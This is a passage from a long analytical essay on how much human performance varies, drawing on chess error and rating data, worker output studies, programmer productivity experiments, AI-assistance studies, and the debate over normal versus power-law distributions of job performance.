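rating = 3,571 − 15,413 × average error

Average error per move falls by about 0.0065 pawns for each 100 rating points. If this linear trend continued down to beginners, a player rated 800 would average an error of 0.18 pawns per move, 3.6 times the 0.05 of a champion rated 2,800. This extrapolates well beyond the data, and some of Regan's data points between 1,600 and 2,100 already look anomalous, which he thinks may be due to the quality of the games or of their records.

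Two features of the method probably make it understate the difference. First, the logarithm shrinks large blunders, which are presumably much more common among beginners. Losing a queen, worth about nine pawns, from a level position counts as 2.3 pawns. Second, Rybka at that depth was no stronger than the best players it was grading. Estimates from Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster and one of its designers, put its rating at about 2,650 to 2,700. Some of the top players' "errors" must have been good moves that Rybka misjudged.

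### Down to beginners

Online chess sites have games at every level, but they usually report an accuracy percentage instead of average error. Lichess calculates the accuracy of a move from the fall in winning chances, so a move that costs nothing scores 100 percent. Chess.com, the other big site, uses a different formula. An article there, *Accuracy And Ratings On Chess.com*, gives a rule of thumb for rapid games between players of similar strength:

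rating = (average accuracy − 64) × 100

The rule works for accuracies of at least 80 percent, but it gives ratings about 100 points too high for accuracies in the low to middle 70s. With that correction, a beginner rated 800 averages about 73 percent accuracy and a champion rated 2,800 averages about 92 percent, a difference of 19 percentage points. The beginner falls 27 points short of a perfect score, which is about 3.4 times the champion's shortfall of 8 points.

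This is close to the factor of 3.6 from Regan's line, though the agreement may be partly luck, because accuracy is measured in percentage points rather than pawns and Chess.com ratings come from a different group of players. Accuracy scores probably also overstate how well beginners play. Lichess explains that weaker players are more reluctant to resign, and the long one-sided endings that follow are easy to play accurately because most moves hardly affect the result. Stronger players get into more complicated positions, where both sides make more mistakes.

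A third approach is to add up everything a player gives away through mistakes in a game. *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge* (Ismail, 2022) does this in expected points. A win is worth one point, so a total of 1.0 is equivalent to turning a win into a loss. In world championship games, Viswanathan Anand gave away 0.40 points per game and Magnus Carlsen 0.41. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first official champion, gave away 1.30, over three times as much as Carlsen.

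Regan's rating estimates for Steinitz's title matches from 1886 onwards average about 2,315, which implies errors only 1.6 times as large as a 2,800-rated player's. Ismail converts centipawns into points using games that Stockfish played against itself, which penalizes small mistakes heavily. He also includes the opening moves, which modern champions prepare using engines. Two reasonable ways of grading moves can give results that differ by a factor of two for the same player.

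Ismail also calculated an "intelligence score" from moves and results together, and used 20 million ordinary Lichess games to put it on the IQ scale. Carlsen scored 161 in title games, about four standard deviations above average. This exaggerates the difference between grandmasters and ordinary players, because Ismail lowered ordinary players' scores for facing weak opponents but didn't adjust grandmasters' scores in the same way.

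### Hard positions and weak players

Mistakes depend on the position as well as the player. Ashton Anderson, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied this in 2016 using endgames with so few pieces left that computers have solved them. Databases of solved positions, known as tablebases, give the result of every move with perfect play. A blunder can therefore be defined, without relying on an engine's evaluation, as a move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

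The three researchers compared the player's skill, the time available and the difficulty of the position as explanations for blunders. According to the summary in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026), difficulty mattered most, so the position is a better guide to whether a player blundered than the player's skill is.

Skill can still be important in deciding games. How well a factor predicts blunders depends partly on how much it varies in the sample, and positions vary from trivial to nearly impossible. Over a whole game, both players face some easy positions and some hard ones, so much of the effect of difficulty cancels out, while greater skill helps the same player on every move.

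Park found another way an engine's grades can mislead. He took 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish considers level to within 10 centipawns and that Lichess players often reach. After he allowed for the players' ratings, the results still favoured White in some positions and Black in others, typically by about 2 percentage points. The same positions favoured the same side when he repeated the analysis with a separate group of accounts, and the disfavoured side also took longer to think. On the Lichess curve, losing about 20 centipawns from a level position worsens a player's results by the same 2 points. The study isn't yet peer reviewed, and players who choose a particular opening may be better at it than their ratings indicate. But it suggests that a move can lose a few centipawns and still be a good practical choice if the resulting position is hard for the opponent to play.

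### How a small edge adds up over 40 moves

A simple model shows how modest differences in moves can produce extreme results. Suppose that each time both players have moved, the balance shifts towards the stronger player by δ centipawns on average, with a standard deviation of σ. The shifts are independent and follow a normal distribution, and whoever is ahead after n moves wins. The average lead after n moves is nδ. Luck partly cancels out, so its standard deviation is only σ√n. The stronger player's chance of winning is therefore

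P(win) = Φ(δ√n / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above the mean. The table uses n = 40 and σ = 100.

| Average edge per move | Moves on which the stronger player does better | Games won | Equivalent rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 centipawns | 54% | 74% | 180 |
| 20 centipawns | 58% | 90% | 375 |
| 40 centipawns | 66% | 99.4% | 900 |
| 67 centipawns | 75% | 99.999% | 2,000 |

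In the last row, the weaker player does better on a quarter of the moves but wins only about one game in 100,000. This is because, over 40 moves, the stronger player's edge grows fortyfold while the effect of luck grows only by a factor of 6.3, the square root of 40.

The rating gap depends heavily on the length of the game. If games ended after ten moves, the two players in the last row would be only about 700 points apart, even though they played each move just as well as before. Part of the 2,000-point gap between a beginner and a champion therefore comes from the rules of chess, which give the better player many chances to benefit from the same advantage. This is a clear case of the third view, because the edge per move and the result are defined separately.

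Regan's figures allow a rough test of the model. His 2,700-rated and 2,200-rated players have average errors of 0.057 and 0.088. The model also requires an estimate of how much errors vary from move to move. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (Zhou, Fu and Yang, 2026) assumes that errors follow an exponential distribution, in which the standard deviation equals the mean. On that assumption, the stronger player has an edge of 0.3 standard deviations per move, and the model predicts that he takes 97 percent of the points. The Elo formula gives 95 percent, so the model only slightly overestimates the stronger player's score.

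That is unsurprising, since the model leaves out draws and treats every move as a separate decision, while real players follow plans over several moves. It also doesn't account for single blunders that end the game. If huge blunders are more common in real games than under the exponential distribution, luck matters more than it does in the model.

Zhou and colleagues also accumulate evidence move by move, to make ratings respond faster when a player improves. On Lichess data, their system reached each new rating level only 0.28 games sooner on average than ordinary Elo ratings. The moves in a game evidently contain some information about skill that the result doesn't, but that information is noisy.

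### Have engines made people play better?

The best human players have improved over time, so the top of the human range can move. Regan rates Howard Staunton's play in his major matches at about 1,940. Staunton was a leading player of the 1840s, but that rating is closer to today's club players than to today's champion. Some of the gain since then must come from accumulated knowledge, which players learn from books, coaches and now engines.

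In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) tested whether chess engines have raised the level of top play. They used Stockfish 16 to grade more than 11.6 million decisions from games played between 1985 and 2021. The games involved the top 20 players of each year, the top 20 under the age of 20 and the top 20 over 65. About half of the decisions were their opponents'. The researchers left out the first ten moves, which elite players often know by heart, and everything after move 60.

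The best players improved fairly steadily over the four decades. The juniors improved sharply in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet arrived. Neural-network engines, which spread from about 2018, had no significant effect on the best players by 2021.

The share of moves that matched Stockfish's choice correlated with the rating of the best engine available that year at 0.75 among the top 20, but only 0.18 among the seniors. This is weak evidence that engines helped those who used them most, because engines and top players both improved over the period, and any two things that rise over time will be correlated. The juniors' jump is more informative because it happened at a specific time, but computers and the internet arrived together, so the study can't separate their effects.

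The evidence that AI has improved human play is stronger for Go than for chess. Bilalić and colleagues describe research in which the quality of professional moves stayed roughly level until a free neural-network engine appeared in 2017, then rose by two percentage points in less than two years. Korean players doing military service without access to the engine showed no significant improvement. Chess may differ because its players had already trained with superhuman engines for over a decade, so they had less to learn from neural-network engines.

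Regan and Haworth found that players with the same rating made moves of about the same quality in the late 1970s, the early 1990s and the late 2000s, which suggests that chess ratings have not become inflated. The top players' ratings have risen, but their moves have improved too.

### From random moves to perfect play

To place the human range on a wider scale, we need reference points below the weakest people and above the best. A program that picks legal moves at random is a natural lower point. It is hard to rate because it would lose almost every game to anyone who knows how to capture an undefended piece. The lowest human ratings are already close to zero, and ratings can be negative, so a random mover might plausibly be rated anywhere from a few hundred points below zero to a few hundred above.

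Bilalić and colleagues give Stockfish 16 a rating of over 3,550 and Carlsen 2,851, and say the engine would win about 99.9 percent of the time. For a 700-point gap, the Elo formula gives the stronger player an expected score of 98.3 percent, so Carlsen could expect between one and two points from 100 games, almost all from draws. This estimate is rough because engines get their ratings mainly by playing other engines.

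Nobody knows how far Stockfish is from perfect play. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) notes that even the best engines can't determine the optimal move in most positions. They can do so only in endgames with very few pieces and in positions where they can see a forced mate or a forced draw. In all other positions, an engine's grade is only a very strong player's estimate. In Ismail's figures for games between engines, the best version of Stockfish had a negative loss, −0.29 points per game, because it played better than the engines that graded it.

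Regan's line puts an average error of zero at a rating of 3,571, but it can't hold that far if Rybka, the engine grading the moves, makes mistakes itself. A player with no errors by Rybka's grading would always make Rybka's preferred move, and so would play exactly like Rybka at the search depth used for grading, at about 2,650 to 2,700.

Regan's other argument is better because it doesn't depend on a grader. If a 2,800-rated player drew one game in fifty against a perfect opponent and lost the rest, he would score 1 percent, which corresponds to a gap of 798 points and puts perfect play just under 3,600. The draw rate is a guess, but the argument shows why draws limit how high ratings can go. If Stockfish drew half its games against a perfect player and lost the rest, it would be rated only 191 points lower, however many of its moves were imperfect.

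If the scale runs from a random mover at zero to Stockfish at 3,550, the human range of 800 to 2,850 covers 58 percent of it. The share is 51 percent if the random mover is at −500 and 65 percent if it is at 400. So people occupy at least half of the scale in rating points, as the wide view would predict.

The comparison looks very different in average error than in rating points. Suppose a random move is as bad, on average, as losing a pawn from a level position, which is 0.69 on Regan and Haworth's scale and probably an underestimate. On Regan's extrapolated line, the beginner averages 0.18 and the champion just under 0.05, so the human range covers less than a fifth of the distance from random moves to zero error. The beginner is about three-quarters of the way from random moves to zero error, but less than a quarter of the way from the random mover to Stockfish in rating points.

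## How much workers differ in simple and complex jobs

In many jobs, psychologists can count what each person produces in a week or a month, though they can't grade everything an employee does the way an engine grades chess moves. These counts can help show whether people differ more at difficult work than at easy work. The results from the simple mental tasks conflicted on this question. Wechsler's ratios rose with task complexity, but the Glasgow participants differed more on the simpler of the two reaction tests.

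Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, grouped jobs by how much information the worker has to process and estimated the standard deviation of output as a percentage of the mean (SDp) for each group. It was about 19 percent in low-complexity jobs, 32 percent in medium-complexity jobs and 48 percent in high-complexity jobs. *How much does performance differ between people?*, a literature review by Daniel and Todd, gives mail carriers, cooks and physicians as examples of the three levels.

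Hunter and his co-authors kept sales jobs separate because salespeople differ considerably more than other workers do. One likely reason is that most sales attempts fail. A seller who persuades 6 percent of customers sells twice as much as one who persuades 3 percent, although both fail almost every time.

The differences are also large in dollar terms. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, estimate that the standard deviation of the dollar value of workers' output is at least 40 percent of the average salary. In a job that pays $40,000, a worker one standard deviation above average, who outperforms about five-sixths of the others, therefore produces output worth at least $16,000 a year more than an average worker's.

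### From standard deviations to ratios

SDp can be converted into a ratio between a very good worker and a very poor one if we assume a shape for the distribution. On a normal curve, the 99th and 1st percentiles are 2.326 standard deviations above and below the mean, so

ratio = (1 + 2.326 × SDp) / (1 − 2.326 × SDp)

At 19 percent, this is 1.442/0.558, or about 2.6. The table also shows the ratio for a log-normal distribution with the same SDp.

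| Complexity of job | SDp | 84th percentile compared with 16th, normal | 99th compared with 1st, normal | 99th compared with 1st, log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19% | 1.5 times | 2.6 times | 2.4 times |
| Medium | 32% | 1.9 times | 6.8 times | 4.3 times |
| High | 48% | 2.8 times | impossible | 8.3 times |

Output in high-complexity jobs can't follow a normal curve, because about one worker in 54 would then have negative output, and the worker at the 1st percentile would produce minus 12 percent of the average. A count of output, such as patients seen, can't fall below zero, even though a surgeon or a programmer can do more harm than good. Daniel and Todd report that Hunter's team found output looked normal in the simpler jobs but not in these.

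Even when SDp is 32 percent, as in medium-complexity jobs, the normal curve is unreliable far from the mean. Wechsler's cut-offs are the 2nd and 999th of 1,000 people. The curve gives a ratio of about 39 between these two workers' output, because it puts the 2nd-worst worker at only 5 percent of the average. Using the unrounded SDp of 31.8 percent reduces the ratio to 35.

Daniel and Todd use the normal curve to estimate that the top 1 percent of workers produce 3.0 percent of total output in low-complexity jobs and 3.7 percent in medium-complexity jobs. Both figures seem to be about twice what they should be. By their own calculation, the best of 10,000 workers in a low-complexity job produces only 1.7 times as much as the median worker, so the top 1 percent can't average three times as much as everyone else. The normal curve gives 1.5 and 1.8 percent, which means the very best workers in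 simple jobs add little to the total.

### What the corrections do

The figures of 19, 32 and 48 percent are not raw data. Hunter and colleagues made two corrections that push in opposite directions.

The first removes measurement error, such as the effect of a broken machine or an easy batch of work on one week's count. Suppose workers' output in a given week has a standard deviation of 25 percent of the mean, and their counts in two different weeks correlate at 0.64. The standard deviation from stable differences between workers is then 25 times the square root of 0.64, or 20 percent of the mean.

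The other correction is for range restriction, because current employees differ less than applicants would. The 20 percent becomes 27 percent if employees vary three-quarters as much as applicants, and 40 percent if they vary half as much. The same raw counts could therefore put a job below the medium-complexity average or most of the way to the high-complexity average, depending on an estimate of how rejected applicants would have performed.

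Applicants are the right reference population for an employer deciding whom to hire, but they are far from representative of all adults, especially in complex jobs. Almost anyone can apply to deliver mail, while applicants for a physician's post have already finished medical school. Including all adults would widen the range of performance in both jobs, but much more in medicine, where most people couldn't do the work at all.

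Measurement error also explains why SDp was found to be smaller among workers on piece rates, who earn a fixed amount per item, than among workers on hourly pay. Output counts for hourly workers contain more measurement error, and correcting for it removes the difference. For example, an SDp of 20 percent with a week-to-week correlation of 0.56 and an SDp of 16 percent with a correlation of 0.88 both fall to 15 percent. Schmidt and Hunter, who found the difference in 1983, concluded that incentive pay makes workers more alike, perhaps by getting the less motivated ones to try harder. Piece rates seem instead to make each worker's output steadier without narrowing the gaps between workers. So those gaps are unlikely to be just a result of some people making less effort on an hourly wage.

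### Reasons to doubt the pattern

Much of the evidence on workers' output is old, and most of it is about simple jobs. Researchers counted the output of silk weavers and bobbin winders in the 1920s, butter wrappers in the 1940s and chocolate dippers in the 1950s. According to Hunter and colleagues, the 1983 review had 40 sets of data, 29 from workers on ordinary pay and 11 from workers on piece rates, and most covered blue-collar or routine clerical work. The estimate for complex jobs is therefore the least certain of the three, although it is the most relevant to research and management.

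Counts also don't measure quality. This is a minor problem with wrapped butter, since a badly wrapped pack is easy to spot, but a lawyer who drafts twice as many contracts may be leaving more loopholes in them. Counts exaggerate the differences between workers if the fastest are careless, and understate them if the fastest are also the most accurate.

Simple jobs could show a narrow range of output partly because nobody in them is free to produce much more than anyone else, so the difficulty of the work might not be the cause of the pattern. A machine that runs at a fixed speed limits how much its best operator can produce, and factory workers have often held their output down to an informal quota. Professionals usually have more control over their pace, their hours and which cases they take.

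Tests taken by job applicants provide some evidence that the pattern reflects ability. Schmidt and Hunter, using data from more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs, report that the correlation between scores on tests of general mental ability and later job performance is 0.23 in completely unskilled jobs, 0.51 in jobs of medium complexity and 0.58 in professional and managerial jobs. Multiplying each correlation by the SDp for that level gives the extra output to expect from an applicant who scores one standard deviation above average. The result is about 4 percent in unskilled jobs, 16 percent in medium-complexity jobs and 28 percent in professional ones.

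Performance follows test scores more closely in complex jobs, and there would be no obvious reason for this if the wider spread in those jobs were only noise or freedom over working hours. But most of the studies measured performance by supervisors' ratings rather than output, and the correlations depend on similar corrections. Daniel and Todd think it is unclear how well mental ability predicts performance in typical jobs. Even a correlation of 0.58 accounts for only a third of the variance in performance.

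### Programmers and the 28-to-1 ratio

Programming is a good test because it is complex work and researchers can give many people the same task. The most famous result comes from an experiment at the System Development Corporation in California. *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1968) describes the experiment. It tested whether programmers find errors faster when they work directly at a terminal ("online") or when they hand in a job and wait two hours for the result ("offline").

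Twelve professional programmers, with an average of seven years' experience, each wrote and debugged two programs. One program evaluated algebraic equations and the other found the only path through a maze of 20 by 20 cells. Each programmer debugged one program online and the other offline. Timing started when the program compiled without serious errors and stopped when it handled a standard set of test inputs correctly.

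The differences between the programmers overshadowed the comparison that the experiment was about:

| Measure | Highest | Lowest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours debugging the algebra program | 170 | 6 | 28 |
| Hours debugging the maze program | 26 | 1 | 26 |
| Hours writing the algebra program | 111 | 7 | 16 |
| Hours writing the maze program | 50 | 2 | 25 |

Lampson (1967) had already criticised the original report of this experiment for not considering what its numbers meant, but the 28-to-1 ratio still became famous.

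More than thirty years later, Prechelt (1999) reanalyzed the raw data in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*. The ratio of 28 compares people across the online and offline groups, even though offline hours included time spent waiting for results. Within a single group, the largest ratio is 14. Three of the twelve programmers used assembly language, which is much more laborious than the recommended high-level language, and two of these three were the slowest of all. Without them the ratio falls to 9.5, which is still a big difference for experienced people doing the same job.

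Prechelt also objected to comparing the best with the worst, because the ratio grows with the size of the group. He preferred to divide the median time of the slower half by that of the faster half, or the median time of the slowest quarter by that of the fastest quarter. He applied both measures to 1,491 work times from 614 people in many software experiments. The slowest quarter typically took two to three times as long as the fastest quarter. The slower half usually took less than twice as long as the faster half, except in tasks that involved writing programs, where the ratio varied more. In a 1984 field study by DeMarco and Lister, with 166 professional developers from 35 organisations, the ratio between the halves was 1.9.

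The same group of programmers can show both these modest ratios and much larger ones, depending on which people are compared. The standard deviation in Prechelt's data was typically about half the mean. A log-normal distribution with that spread gives a ratio of 1.9 between the slower and faster halves and 3.0 between the slowest and fastest quarters, close to what he found. The same distribution gives a ratio of 9 between the 99th and 1st percentiles. In a typical group of 12 people, the slowest would take about 4.7 times as long as the fastest, and in a group of 1,000, about 21 times as long.

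Most of the extreme ratios come from very slow people rather than very fast ones. *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (Third Bit, 2022) reports how long people took to write the same program in Java in a later experiment by Prechelt. The fastest took 3.8 hours and the slowest 63, a ratio of 17. The fastest was only 1.9 times as fast as the person a quarter of the way down the ranking, while the slowest took 3.4 times as long as the person three-quarters of the way down.

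Third Bit concludes that good programmers are about four times as productive as average ones, apparently because the 90th percentile is 3.7 times the median. But these figures are hours taken, so the 90th percentile is a slow programmer, and the comparison shows that an average programmer is nearly four times as fast as a poor one.

The standard deviation of the programmers' times, half the mean, is also close to the 48 percent for high-complexity jobs, but the match is partly a coincidence. The 48 percent is for job applicants and is corrected for measurement error, while the programmers were mostly students and their times are uncorrected. If the same people's times on two similar tasks correlated at 0.5, the stable differences between them would have a standard deviation of only about 35 percent of the mean.

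Within programming, harder tasks don't clearly produce larger differences. The algebra program was longer and harder than the maze program. In debugging, Prechelt's ratio between the slower and faster halves was higher for algebra (3.3) than for the maze (2.4), but in writing the programs it was lower (3.7 compared with 7.2). With six people in each group, neither result means much. In the larger collection, Prechelt found no sign that longer tasks produced more variation, and if anything, they tended to produce less. Length isn't the same as complexity, but these results give little support to the idea that differences must grow as the work gets harder.

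Completion times also miss differences in quality. In most of the experiments in the larger collection, some people finished sooner by handing in worse work. Times varied least in code reviews, where reviewers look for defects in somebody else's program. A reviewer can stop at almost any point, so Prechelt suspects that the better reviewers found more defects instead of finishing earlier. If so, measuring only time would greatly understate how much reviewers differ.

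### Does AI assistance make workers more alike?

Tools can widen or narrow the differences in what workers produce, even when the workers' abilities stay the same. *Equalizer or amplifier?* (Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with older machines. A crane lets a weak person lift as much as a strong one, but a strong person can do more with a hammer.

Most of the studies they review suggest that AI works more like the crane, narrowing the gap between workers. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant made inexperienced and less skilled customer-support agents much more productive. It did little for the others and may have made some slightly worse. A 2024 working paper by Hoffmann and colleagues found that a code-completion tool helped less able programmers most. An experiment published in *Science* in 2023 found that ChatGPT helped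 weaker writers most on professional writing tasks. A likely explanation is that the assistant passes on methods the best workers already use.

Chess learners are an exception. Riedl and Bogert (2024) found that access to AI feedback helped strong players more than weak ones, which widened the gap between them. Feedback after a game helps only if the player can understand it and later apply it without the engine, whereas a support agent can send the suggested reply as it is. Similarly, Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that high-school mathematics students with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did better on practice exercises but worse on later exams taken without it. A tool can therefore raise weaker workers' output without raising their ability, and may even lower their ability.

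Bigoni and colleagues call the evidence "fragmentary and inconclusive". They expect more able people to gain more under a tight deadline, because such people are quicker to ask the right question and spot a wrong answer, but think less able people may catch up if time is unlimited. They propose large experiments to test this, which nobody has yet run.

Whether a tool narrows the gap between workers can also depend on how the gap is measured. Suppose one customer-service agent resolves two problems an hour and another resolves four. If AI raises those rates to four and seven, the better agent's lead grows from two problems an hour to three, but the ratio of their rates falls from 2 to 1.75.

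In all of these studies, workers with AI assistants still did much of the job themselves. If an AI system did a task better than any human and its users could add nothing, they would all produce the same work, and SDp would fall to zero however much their own abilities differed. Workplace output therefore becomes a poorer guide to differences in human ability as AI takes over more of a job. Output counts from before these assistants existed, including those for silk weavers, may remain the best evidence of those differences.

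## Whether job performance follows a bell curve or a power law

SDp measures how much workers vary, but how far ahead the very best are also depends on the shape of the distribution. If performance follows a normal curve, the best of 1,000 workers is barely better than the second best. If it follows a power law, the best can be several times better than the second best, and most people are below average.

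Personnel psychologists long assumed that job performance follows a normal curve. Some advised that if one employee sold far more than everyone else, firms should drop that person from the data or adjust the person's sales to a more "reasonable" value. Data treated this way will look fairly normal whatever the true distribution is.

### Five studies of stars

O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, tested the assumption that job performance follows a bell curve on 198 samples totaling 633,263 people. They left out supervisors' ratings, partly because employers often tell managers to fit their ratings to a bell curve.

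| Group | People | Measure of performance | Samples closer to a power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 490,185 | Articles in the five leading journals of their field, 2000 to 2009 | 54 of 54 |
| Entertainers | 17,750 | Award nominations, bestsellers, places in critics' rankings | 42 of 42 |
| Politicians | 42,745 | Times elected, or length of service | 31 of 42 |
| Athletes' successes | 25,283 | Goals, points, wins, medals | 42 of 43 |
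| Athletes' failures | 57,300 | Fielding errors, yellow cards, penalty minutes | 17 of 17 |

They fitted a normal curve and a power law to each sample and compared the two using chi-square, which measures how badly a curve fits. To calculate it, you sort people into groups, such as those with one article, those with two and so on, and add up this quantity over all the groups:

(observed number − expected number)² / expected number

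The power law had the lower chi-square in 186 of the 198 samples.

A normal curve clearly does not fit these counts. The 25,006 agricultural researchers averaged 1.91 articles, with a standard deviation of 2.54. Under a normal curve, about 35 of them would have ten or more articles, but 460 did. Of the 3,313 people nominated for a Grammy, 64 had more than ten nominations, compared with 5 under a normal curve.

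This is much weaker evidence for a power law, the only alternative O'Boyle and Aguinis tried. Among researchers, the average chi-square was 44 trillion for the normal curve and 23,888 for the power law. The ratio is so large because chi-square divides by the expected number of people, which can be tiny. If a normal curve predicts a trillionth of a person with 20 articles and one such person exists, that person alone adds a trillion to the total.

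A curve that fits well has a chi-square roughly equal to the number of groups the data are sorted into. The power law's chi-square for agriculture was about 20,200, far more than the number of groups that article counts could fill. So the power law also fits badly, though far less badly than the normal curve.

### The researchers with no articles

O'Boyle and Aguinis searched for every researcher with at least one article in a leading journal, so their sample omits those who had none, including those who tried and failed. The average was 1.92 articles and 65.8 percent of the researchers were below it, so about two-thirds had exactly one.

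Removing the lower part of a distribution, known as truncation, can make a normal curve look heavily skewed. Imagine 100,000 people whose ability follows a normal curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A profession admits only the 2,275 who score above 130:

| Score | People |
|---|---|
| 130 to 135 | 1,293 |
| 135 to 140 | 599 |
| 140 to 145 | 248 |
| 145 to 150 | 92 |
| 150 to 155 | 31 |
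| Above 155 | 12 |

More than half of the members are in the lowest band, with a long tail above them. Their mean is 135.6 and their standard deviation is 5.1. A normal curve fitted to the members alone would put about three of them more than three standard deviations above the mean, but there would be 35. That excess is nearly as large as the one O'Boyle and Aguinis found in agriculture, even though ability in the whole population follows a normal curve exactly.

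Truncation makes the sample more skewed but narrows the gap between the median and the best. The best of the 100,000 people would score about 165, which is 65 points above the population's median but only 31 above the profession's.

But truncation can't explain all of the skew in publications. If you cut off the lower part of a normal curve, the standard deviation of what remains is always smaller than its average distance from the cut-off. In the example, the standard deviation is 5.1 points and the average distance is 5.6. The agricultural researchers averaged 0.91 articles above the minimum of one, so truncation alone would give a standard deviation below 0.91, but theirs was 2.54.

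### Long careers without star politicians

Counts can also be skewed when nobody is better than anyone else. The 8,976 people who had served in the US House of Representatives averaged 3.42 terms. Under a normal curve, at most 13 of them would have served more than 13 terms, but 173 did.

If every member had the same 70.8 percent chance of returning after each term, the average would still be 3.42 terms, and about 100 members would serve more than 13. Luck could therefore explain more than half of the excess over the normal curve, even if members did not differ in political skill. Safe seats could account for some of the rest.

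The politicians were also the group with the most exceptions. All 11 were lists of the members of one legislature in a single year, while the samples covering a legislature's whole history all favoured the power law. O'Boyle and Aguinis suggest that elections hide outstanding politicians, because a win by 1 percent counts the same as a win by 25 percent, but the choice of whom to include may have mattered more.

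### Seven conditions for a fair measure

Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that the extreme skew may come from the measures rather than the people. The paper sets out seven conditions that a measure must meet before it can be used to judge the shape of the distribution of job performance. Most of the examples below come from the kinds of data O'Boyle and Aguinis used.

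1. It reflects behaviour. An Emmy nomination also depends on the voters.
2. It combines several behaviours. Hitting home runs is only one part of playing baseball well.
3. It includes the full range of performers, not just those who reached a leading journal.
4. It covers the full range of performance. A count of leading articles gives the same zero to someone who narrowly missed and someone who wrote nothing.
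5. It covers a fixed period. Career points in basketball mix players who lasted one season with players who lasted fifteen.
6. It compares people in similar jobs. In baseball, a shortstop has more chances to make an error than a right fielder.
7. Motivation doesn't distort it. Salespeople may stop trying once they reach a quota.

Beck and colleagues used data from workplaces, laboratories, athletics and computer simulations. They found that a normal curve fitted better when measures came closer to meeting the conditions, but a highly skewed curve could fit better when a measure failed one or more of them. If they are right, the best worker in an ordinary job outperforms the median worker by a modest multiple, as in the SDp estimates for simple jobs.

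O'Boyle and Aguinis had anticipated part of this criticism and repeated their tests within single teams over a single season, which fixes the period and removes differences between clubs. The power law still fitted better in 84 of 94 comparisons of successes and 52 of 67 of failures. However, the samples of successes had only 9 to 30 athletes each, too few to learn much about the tail of the distribution, and all of these athletes had already made it into a professional team.

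The second condition also makes a bell curve more likely, because adding together many separate influences tends to produce one. The condition is reasonable for a receptionist, whose value to an employer is spread over hundreds of small tasks, but less reasonable for an inventor, whose best patent may be worth more than all their others combined.

### Behaviour or results

Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues (2016), in *Cumulative Advantage*, responded that they define performance by its results, while Beck's team defines it by what people do at work. To avoid confusion, they renamed what they measure "productivity". They also quoted Beck's team as agreeing that the variables in the original studies were very far from normally distributed. So the two sides mostly disagree about which quantity to call "performance", and the same workers could behave similarly but get very different results.

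Aguinis and colleagues explain the difference by cumulative advantage. In American football, the more passes a team's best receiver catches, the more often the quarterback throws to him, so his lead in catches grows even if he gets no better relative to his teammates.

Their analysis of 229 datasets found that a power law was more likely in complex jobs and in jobs where people control their own work. It was less likely where something limits how much anyone can produce. This fits the larger SDp in complex jobs, though it doesn't show how much of the pattern comes from ability.

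Chambers (2016), in *Evaluating Indicators of Job Performance*, found that managers' ratings fitted a normal curve best, while objective measures fitted an exponential one, which is skewed to the right. But a company may ask its managers to give 40 percent of employees a three, 25 percent a two, 25 percent a four, 5 percent a one and 5 percent a five. The ratings will then form a bell curve even if the employees' performance doesn't.

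Ratings can look normal without such a rule. In *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think*, Marritt simulated a firm that each year hired the 200 of 1,000 applicants who scored highest on an imperfect test and dismissed the weakest 5 percent of its employees. Ability was normally distributed among the applicants but visibly lopsided among the employees after five years. The employees' ratings still looked close to normal because about half of the variation in them was random error. The simulation shows that a bell curve in a firm's ratings is poor evidence of how ability is distributed among its staff, though its results depend on assumptions about who gets hired and who leaves.

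### Telling a power law from a log-normal

Showing that a power law fits better than a normal curve doesn't rule out the many other skewed curves. In 2009, Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman published what became the usual method for comparing such curves. It uses likelihood, which is how probable the observed data would be if a given curve were correct.

1. Choose a minimum m and keep only the n people above it, since a power law may hold only in the tail.
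2. Find the exponent that makes their results most likely. With P(X > x) = (m/x)^α, this is α = n / Σ ln(x/m). For five people at 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2.2 and 5 times the minimum, the logarithms add up to 3.23, so α is 5/3.23, or 1.55.
3. Repeat this for other minimums, and keep the one for which the largest gap between the observed and predicted cumulative shares is smallest.
4. Generate many artificial samples from the fitted power law. If at least 90 percent of them fit better than the real data do, reject the power law.
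5. Fit a log-normal curve to the same people and compare the likelihoods.

The last step uses the height f(x) of each curve at each person's result:

R = Σ [ln f(x) for the power law − ln f(x) for the log-normal]

A positive R favours the power law, but it may be positive by chance. If the differences inside the sum have a standard deviation of s, then R has a standard error of s√n. Suppose there are 400 people, s is 0.5 and R is 5. The standard error is then 10, so R is only half a standard error above zero. That is too close to zero to favour either curve, even though the data are e⁵, or about 148, times as likely under the power law.

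Samples often can't distinguish a power law from a log-normal distribution because the two curves can have similar shapes. On logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line and a log-normal curve bends downwards. The log-normal curve's slope steepens by ln(10)/σ² each time output rises tenfold, which is 2.3 when σ is 1 but only 0.26 when σ is 3. A log-normal curve with a large σ therefore looks almost straight, and few people are at the very top, where the bend would show. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) similarly warns that "power law" is a catchy label but identifying the right distribution is statistically hard.

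### Several kinds of heavy tail

Aguinis later helped revise his earlier conclusion. In *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, Joo, Aguinis and Bradley (2017) criticised the chi-square comparisons for treating distributions as either normal or not. They used software based largely on code by Clauset, Shalizi and a colleague to compare how well seven curves fit 229 samples of output, including some from bank tellers, grocery checkers and call-centre staff. They sorted the curves into four categories and proposed a different cause for each category.

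| Category | Proposed cause |
|---|---|
| Pure power law | A few people have huge, unpredictable jumps in output |
| Log-normal | Past output makes later output grow faster |
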